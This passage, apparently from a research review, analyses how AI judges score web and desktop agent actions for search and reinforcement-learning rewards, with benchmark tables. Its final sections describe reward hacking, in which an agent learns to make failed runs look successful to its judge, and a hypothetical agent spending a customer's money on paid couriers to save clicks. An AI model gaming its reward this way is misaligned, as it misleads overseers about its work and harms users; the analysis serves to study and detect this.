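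For plain best-of-N, the run without search comes close to this test, because picking at random from five proposals gives the same odds of success as making one proposal if the agent uses the same prompt and settings. *Majority of the Bests* (2025), which analyses best-of-N for problems with a final answer, reaches the same conclusion about a judge with uninformative scores. Sampling five proposals therefore doesn't explain Web-Shepherd's gain by itself.

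Majority voting, which picks the most common of several proposed actions, would be a harder baseline for judges to beat. If an agent proposes the right action 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the most common of five independent proposals would be right 68% of the time. The published comparisons for Web-Shepherd, WebDreamer and GUI-PRA don't include majority voting, so some of their gains might be possible without a judge.

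Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Web-Shepherd's 8B model as the judge in the same search led to 17 more completed tasks with the GPT-4o-mini agent and 21 more with the GPT-4o agent. This is good evidence that the choice of judge mattered.

WebDreamer also tested its judge without predictions of what each action would do, and the agent did only slightly better than with no search. When an untrained Qwen2-VL-7B made the predictions, the gain from search disappeared on two of the three benchmarks, although GPT-4o was still the judge. The quality of the predictions seems to have mattered more than being able to choose among actions.

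Yet *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* found that GPT-4o's descriptions of an action's result identified the right page out of two no more often than chance. Perhaps a rough prediction is enough to rule out a plainly bad action but not to separate two similar ones, though nobody has tested this directly.

A judge can also score poorly on recorded steps but still help agents during live search. Web-Shepherd did much worse than GPT-4o on the WebArena steps in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but it improved two agents in Kim and colleagues' live test on WebArena-lite. That test did not include GPT-4o as a judge, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o would have helped the agents more.

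### Why the winning action is often overrated

When an agent takes the action with the highest judge score, it tends to pick one that the judge has overrated, because each score includes some error. Suppose the candidates are all equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen action's score will be too high by an average of about 0.12 with five candidates and 0.19 with 20.

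Random errors like these make search less useful, but they don't make the agent worse than it would be without a judge. *Majority of the Bests* models the judge's score as the correct score plus random noise. As the noise grows, the success rate falls toward the agent's rate without a judge.

Consistent errors by the judge are more dangerous because they can make the agent worse as the search grows. Suppose that at a certain kind of step, the agent wrongly proposes "Select all" 5% of the time, and the judge always gives it the top score. Without search, the agent makes this mistake at 5% of such steps. With search, the judge picks "Select all" whenever it is among the proposals, so the error rate rises to 23% with five proposals and 64% with 20.

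This may be what happened to the GPT-4o-mini agent when GPT-4o-mini judged its actions without a checklist. The agent completed 13 fewer tasks than it did without search, though some of that difference could be random variation. On WebRewardBench, the same judge gave the expert's action the top score at only 5.8% of WebArena steps. That is well below chance, though ties may explain part of the gap. Using the same model as agent and judge may make the problem worse, because whatever led the model to propose a wrong action can also lead it to score that action highly.

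Averaging several scores reduces only random errors. Averaging Koh and colleagues' 20 answers per page would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 4.5. But if the judge makes the same error about a button every time, the average will be just as wrong.

Overrating an action is especially harmful when the action ends the task, because the agent then can't recover. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, the user asked how many items were on a to-do list. At two steps in a row, the judge gave 10 out of 10 both to answering "3" and to declaring the task complete without an answer, even though the second action would have failed the task. At the next step, the judge scored both actions correctly, and the agent gave the answer.

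### When an attempt buys a ticket

Best-of-N can also work on whole attempts, where the agent does the task several times and the judge picks the best result. This suits test sites that researchers can reset, or tasks that only involve reading, such as finding the cheapest flight to Lisbon.

Making several attempts doesn't work if the task is to buy a flight, because every successful attempt buys another ticket. The attempts can also interfere with each other, because the first may take the last cheap seat.

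Ordinary tree search carries out each proposed action to see where it leads, so it could make an unwanted purchase by clicking "Buy now". WebDreamer and WebOperator avoid this by scoring actions before carrying them out, but the judge must then rely on a predicted outcome or the current page, and either can be misleading.

An agent can still use search for most of a task like booking a flight. It can freely compare dates, airlines and baggage rules because none of that commits the user to anything. It has to stop exploring at the payment page because it can buy the ticket only once.

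## Using judges to filter data and reward training

During search, a judge has to grade actions every time the agent runs. A developer can instead use the judge to train the agent, so that it later chooses better actions without the judge. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the runs that the judge accepted, while reinforcement learning can also use the failed ones.

### What a filter lets into the training set

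A filter's precision and recall determine what the agent will imitate. For every 100 runs that really succeeded,

bad runs admitted = good runs admitted × (1 / precision − 1).

The table applies this to Lù and colleagues' 2025 results on AgentRewardBench. The last column uses an assumed agent success rate of 26.7%, the average in that test set.

| Filter | Good runs admitted | Bad runs admitted | Bad share of the training set | Attempts needed for 1,000 good runs |
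|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with final accessibility tree | 83 | 36 | 30% | about 4,500 |
| Rule-based checks | 56 | 11 | 16% | about 6,700 |

GPT-4o accepts 27 more good runs than the rules do, and 25 more bad ones. None of the training studies discussed here fine-tuned the same agent on both a judge-filtered set and a rule-filtered set, so it isn't clear which would produce the better agent. The counts alone aren't enough to tell, because a failed run can contain many correct steps and the rules reject some kinds of good run more than others. For example, they reject correct answers in unexpected wording, so an agent trained on the runs they accept would see fewer such answers.

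Experiments with a single filter suggest that imitation helps at first but has limits. In *PRO-CUA* (May 2026), He, Yang and colleagues had a small agent, Qwen3-VL-4B, attempt 256 web tasks in each of ten rounds and imitate its own successful runs. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 23.7% on Online-Mind2Web, but only from 27.5% to 29.7% on WebVoyager.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated imitation could even make an agent worse. They first fine-tuned an agent on 412 successful runs by a much larger model, which helped a lot. They then had the agent practise on live websites and imitate the runs that GPT-4.1 accepted. Its success rate on test tasks fell below 30%, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it above 50%. GPT-4.1 also graded these tests, so the decline isn't just a disagreement between two judges. However, the reinforcement-learning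 version also skipped tasks on which every attempt got the same reward, which may explain part of its advantage.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Most of these studies use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i gets reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

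Suppose an agent is asked to return a lamp but keep the kettle from the same order, and two of its eight attempts succeed. If the judge gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If the judge also accepts an attempt that returned both items, all three accepted attempts get +1.29, so training reinforces the mistaken attempt as strongly as each correct one.

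If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight 66% of the time. One reason to reward steps is that the judge's scores can still show which failed attempts came closer. Step rewards could also distinguish the useful clicks in a run from the wasted ones, which a single reward for the whole run can't do.

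### A reward based on human step labels

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model for phone agents on 52,000 actions that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Half came from the AndroidWorld environment and half from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. GPT-4o wrote explanations for the labels but didn't choose them, because the researchers found its judgments less reliable than the human annotators'.

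The reward model reads the instruction, the current screen and the action. Its score, plus a score for using the right format, becomes the reward rₜ for step t. The researchers trained the agent with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a second model, V, to predict how much reward the agent will collect from each screen. The advantage of a step is

Aₜ = Σ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

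Each δ measures how much better a step turned out than V predicted, and the factors γ and λ give less weight to later steps. An action therefore gets credit mainly for its own score and for what happens soon after it.

AndroidWorld's rule-based checks decided whether each agent succeeded, so the final measure didn't depend on the reward model. The percentages correspond to these task counts:

| Agent, all based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B (2025) | Success rate | Tasks completed (of 116) |
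|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8% | 38 |
| PPO, reward for the outcome only | 37.0% | 43 |
| PPO, reward for each step | 40.5% | 47 |
| No further training, reward model picks each action | 37.9% | 44 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.7 points is over the untrained agent. The gain over outcome-only reward is 3.5 points, or four tasks, which could easily be chance. The step reward also relied on 52,000 human labels, half of them from the test environment, so its advantage might be smaller in unfamiliar apps.

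Using the reward model to choose among proposed actions gained 5.1 points without changing the agent. On AndroidControl, this method made the agent match the recorded action type 4.3 points more often, compared with 2.2 points for training on the reward model's scores. But choosing among proposals takes more compute at every step.

### Grading actions the agent never takes

He et al. train an agent without human labels and with much less interaction with live websites. In each round, the agent attempts its tasks and records the screens it reaches. It then proposes several actions for each screen, and a prompted judge marks each proposal 1 or 0. GRPO compares the proposals for the same screen, so each step gets its own credit.

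The judge is given the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the target of the proposed click marked. It isn't given the result, because the agent never carries out these proposals. The judge can therefore reward a click on an inactive button that looks active. In the next round, the agent may click that button and find the page unchanged, and the judge can then mark a second click as redundant. However, the researchers remove runs that never finish before training, so they lose some examples of the agent getting stuck.

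They compared this method with imitation and with a rule-based step reward:

| Training method (2026) | WebVoyager, 4B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B | WebVoyager, 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Imitating successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Rule-based step reward | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
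| Judge's step reward | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

The judge's reward clearly outperformed the rule only on WebVoyager, and the training tasks were variations of WebVoyager tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a set of 72 tasks, so the judge's lead there is five tasks for the smaller agent and four for the larger one. On Online-Mind2Web, the smaller agent did slightly better with the rule.

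The "rule" in this comparison rewards a proposed action for matching what the agent did in an earlier successful run, not for the final result. It therefore penalises valid alternatives and can't use failed runs, because they provide no action to match.

Most of the gain seems to come from training on failed runs too. When both methods used only screens from successful runs, the 4B agent reached 34.7% on WebVoyager with the rule and 36.6% or 36.8% with a judge, depending on the judge's model. With a judge and failed runs included, it reached 42.4%. So about 2 points of the 7.7-point gain came from replacing the rule, and nearly 6 came from the additional screens.

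The two judge models gave similar results, although GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%. GRPO compares each proposal only with others for the same screen, so a lenient judge can still rank them usefully. The researchers add that training averages over many verdicts, while in best-of-N search a single wrong verdict can decide what the agent does. But if the judge always approves the same kind of wrong click, training will teach the agent to make that kind of click.

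GPT-5 graded the final runs. It was not one of the training judges, but it is from the same family as GPT-5-mini and uses the same kind of record. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judging method, which He and colleagues also follow, on GPT-5.2, it accepted 28% of the failed runs in one of their datasets. An agent that learned to make its runs look successful might therefore have passed the final grading too.

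### Replacing the rules with a judge

In July 2026, Wan and colleagues made a more direct comparison between agents trained on SeekJudge's scores and agents trained on OSWorld's rule-based checks. They used the rule-based checks to measure success on separate test tasks, which should favour the agents trained on those checks.

The reward for run i, which has Nᵢ steps, is

Rᵢ = Sᵢ + (2 / Nᵢ) × Σ sᵢₖ.

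Sᵢ is SeekJudge's score for the whole run, and sᵢₖ is its score for step k, from −0.15 for a wrong action to +0.15 for completing a subgoal. Suppose a ten-step run scores 0.70 overall, with three completed subgoals, six neutral steps and one wrong action. The step scores add up to 0.30 and average 0.03, so the reward is 0.70 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.76. Using the average instead of the sum means the agent can't raise its reward just by adding harmless steps.

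The researchers trained two agents separately on three kinds of OSWorld task: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and general operating-system tasks. Each had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. The table shows average test success over five checkpoints during training, with some of the Impress figures worked out from the published averages:

| Agent and tasks (2026) | Rule-based reward | CUAJudge | OS-Themis | SeekJudge | SeekJudge minus rules |
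|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Chrome | 12.8% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 16.2% | +3.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Impress | 30.4% | 33.5% | 32.5% | 38.8% | +8.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, operating system | 25.6% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Chrome | 14.5% | 14.2% | 11.0% | 20.6% | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Impress | 49.3% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 50.1% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, operating system | 26.7% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 24.2% | −2.5 |
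| Average | 26.5% | 24.8% | 24.1% | 29.8% | +3.3 |

SeekJudge beat the rules in five of the six cases, by an average of 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.15. The result is promising, but the evidence is weaker than a difference of about 2.9 standard errors would normally provide, because the researchers estimated the variation between training runs from only three pairs of repeated runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 6.9 points.

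On the training tasks, agents trained with the rules had an average success rate of 51.4%, compared with 43.9% for those trained with SeekJudge. The same rules were used to measure success, so the rule-trained agents had been trained directly on the measure used to score them. With at most 24 training tasks of each kind, they may also have learned details of particular tasks that didn't help with new ones.

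SeekJudge's reward depended partly on OSWorld's rules. A small formula converts SeekJudge's detailed scores into Sᵢ, and the researchers fitted it to about 1,000 runs that those rules had labelled. When they repeated the UI-TARS Impress experiment with a formula fitted to other benchmarks, test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% for rule-based reward.

### Should each step get its own credit?

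GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage under Wan and colleagues' formula, because the step scores affect only the reward for the whole run. They tested what the step scores added by training UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of the reward:

| Reward (2026) | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rules, yes or no | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score for the run | 33.6% |
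| SeekJudge, graded score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores raised success by 5.2 points over the graded score alone, but by only 2.9 points over a yes-or-no verdict. Results from repeated training runs vary by about 2 points, so a single experiment can't establish either gain. The judge had most of its lead over the rules with yes-or-no verdicts alone, so its advantage here doesn't depend on grading steps.

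Another variant added each step's score to that step's own reward, so that good and bad actions in the same run would get different advantages. Compared with the standard version, test success for UI-TARS changed by −1.7 points on Chrome, +1.5 on Impress and −10.0 on operating-system tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the changes on the same tasks were −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3. The average change was about −1.6 points, with no consistent pattern.

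Wrong labels may be the reason, since SeekJudge-9B missed two-thirds of the errors on CUAStepBench and more than half of its flags were false alarms. Averaging the step scores lets some of these mistakes cancel out, but when each step gets its own credit, a wrong label can reinforce a harmful click.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) had more success with separate credit. Its judge, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, divides a finished run into groups of consecutive steps that pursue the same subgoal. It labels each action for whether it worked and whether it helped, and converts the two labels into a score from 0 to 1. It then scores each group in the same way, and reassesses the group scores in light of the rest of the run.

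An action's process reward is its own score multiplied by its group's score. Suppose the agent selects the lamp by ticking "Select all" and then unticking the kettle. If the judge labels the first action as working but harmful, that action scores 0. Unticking the kettle might score 0.8. If the group completes the decisive part of the task, it scores 1.0, and the reward for unticking the kettle is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. If the agent also changes the delivery address, every click may work, but a harmful group scores 0, so each of its steps gets a reward of 0. The judge is told to list what must stay unchanged, which could help it notice side effects, though the researchers didn't measure this.

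They add this information to the ordinary reward for the outcome:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage.

The process advantage compares each step's score with the scores of all steps in the eight attempts at the same task. A mistaken step score can therefore mislead the agent, but the outcome still affects training.

The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. These are the average success rates over three runs:

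| Reward (2026) | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome plus SeekJudge's process reward | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Outcome plus adaptive-group process reward | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The new method gained 4.1 points over outcome-only reward. OSWorld's scripts determined success, so the result didn't depend on the process judge. But the test may have included tasks used for training. Shang and colleagues don't mention separate test tasks, and their percentages fit 46 Chrome tasks and 47 Impress tasks, the same totals as Wan and colleagues' training and test sets combined. If the test did include training tasks, the gain doesn't show that the agent got better at new tasks. In the SeekJudge study, rule-based reward did best on the training tasks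 but not on the test tasks.

SeekJudge's process reward added only 1.0 point here, which fits its weak results with separate step credit in the earlier study. The adaptive-group judge isn't clearly better at identifying errors, though. Its F1 on CUAStepBench is 39.9%, compared with 38.1% for SeekJudge-9B. It finds 57% of the errors, while SeekJudge-9B finds 33%, but only 31% of its flags are correct, compared with 45% for SeekJudge-9B. Perhaps a judge that misses fewer errors is more useful for training, or perhaps the graded scores matter more than the yes-or-no labels that the benchmark tests.

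Its mistakes also show the limits of extra context. Shang and colleagues examined 63 wrong verdicts on the CUARewardBench steps and attributed 26 to not knowing the software and 14 to misreading the screen or the interaction. In one run, the agent had to open the latest email in a folder. The judge took 3/1/2024 to be later than 12/1/2024 and gave a perfect score to the click on the wrong email.

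### Rewarding only the whole run

Yang and colleagues got much larger gains without scoring individual steps for progress. Their agent, based on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, practised on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, with five attempts at a time. GPT-4.1 judged whether each run had succeeded from the agent's answer, its actions and three recent screenshots. A success earned 1 and a failure 0, with a penalty of −1 for runs that ended because of repeated formatting errors. Every step of a run got the same advantage.

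The average success rate on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and the shopping benchmark DeepShop rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after the agent imitated the 412 runs, and to 68.4% after reinforcement learning. On Online-Mind2Web alone, the rate rose from 32.0% to 47.0% and then to 67.0%.

These figures can't be compared with the 28.8% that He and colleagues report for their 4B agent on Online-Mind2Web. The base models, graders and handling of blocked websites all differed, and Yang and colleagues' agent also started from a larger model's successful runs. The figures show only that an agent can improve a lot without step rewards. Step rewards might have helped Yang and colleagues' agent improve further or with fewer attempts.

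The agent received feedback on individual steps as text rather than as a reward. After each action, the browser returned a message about the result, for example that a click had caused no visible navigation or that a page hadn't scrolled. Removing these messages from a shorter version of the training lowered success by 5.2 points on WebVoyager, 8.0 on Online-Mind2Web and 6.6 on DeepShop. Telling the agent directly that an action had no effect may be easier than training a judge to notice it. Fixed rules generate the messages by comparing the page before and after each action, so the agent's account of what it did can't influence them.

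GPT-4o graded the final results on WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini graded those on Online-Mind2Web. This is better than reusing GPT-4.1, but all three are OpenAI language models and could make some of the same mistakes. The researchers examined 100 failed runs and attributed 9% of the failures to unclear tasks or judging errors. Looking only at failed runs can't show how many of the reported successes were false.

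They also trained an 8B judge to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%, almost exactly the same as with GPT-4.1, and the switch saved about $545 in fees per experiment. On AgentRewardBench, the judge's precision was 72.8% and its recall 72.5%. Used as a filter, it would admit about 73 of every 100 successful runs, along with about 27 failed ones.

### When the agent learns what the judge accepts

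A judge's accuracy on stored runs can overstate how well it will work as a reward, because training changes the runs it has to score. If the judge marks a certain kind of failed run as successful, an agent can learn to produce more runs of that kind, which is called reward hacking. This happened when Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it for the role. The agent earned more reward than it did with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but completed far fewer test tasks. In OSReward, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 40% of failed runs as successful.

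Wan and colleagues looked for reward hacking by giving every training run two verdicts, one from the judge and one from OSWorld's rules. The table shows how much each pass rate changed for Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, averaged over the three kinds of task:

| Reward (2026) | Change in judge's pass rate | Change in rules' pass rate | Rise not confirmed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | 25.0 points |
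| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 2.9 |
| Rules | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0 by definition |

The whole unconfirmed rise can't be counted as reward hacking, because the rules also miss real successes. Suppose a check accepts a fraction *a* of successful runs and a fraction *b* of failed ones. If the agent's true success rate rises by 20 points, the check's pass rate rises by 20 × (*a* − *b*). On AgentRewardBench, *a* − *b* was about 0.52 for the rules and 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge. The pass rate would therefore rise by about 10 points under the rules and 14 under the judge, a gap of 4 points even if the agent had exploited nothing.

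SeekJudge's 4.2-point gap could all be of this harmless kind if OSWorld's rules are about as unreliable as AgentRewardBench's, but they may well be more reliable. If a − b is 0.9 for OSWorld's rules, the 9.5-point rise measured with those rules means a true gain of about 10.6 points. The judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points, so at least 3 of those points would have to come from the judge making more mistakes in the agent's favour.

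CUAJudge's gap is too large to explain this way, because even if CUAJudge were perfect, the rules would have to miss five-sixths of the agent's real improvement. The test results are also consistent with reward hacking, since the agent trained with CUAJudge averaged 25.1% success, compared with 30.2% for the agent trained with the rules.

However, a judge with a small gap isn't necessarily effective for training. OS-Themis had the smallest gap of the three judges, but the agent trained with it averaged only 25.6% on the test tasks. The gap for rule-based reward is zero because the judge and the rules are the same thing in that row, so the agent could still have exploited the rules.

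Researchers could measure reward hacking more directly by taking runs from the beginning and end of training that the judge accepted but the rules rejected, and asking people to label them without knowing which stage they came from. If the share of real failures grew, the agent would be learning to exploit the judge. If most runs were real successes at both stages, the gap between the judge and the rules would mainly reflect errors in the rules.

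People would also need to check some runs that both the judge and the rules accepted. Suppose the agent learns to choose a paid courier for every return because that option takes fewer clicks. If neither the judge nor the rules check the fee, both pass rates will rise even though the agent is spending the customer's money to save clicks.
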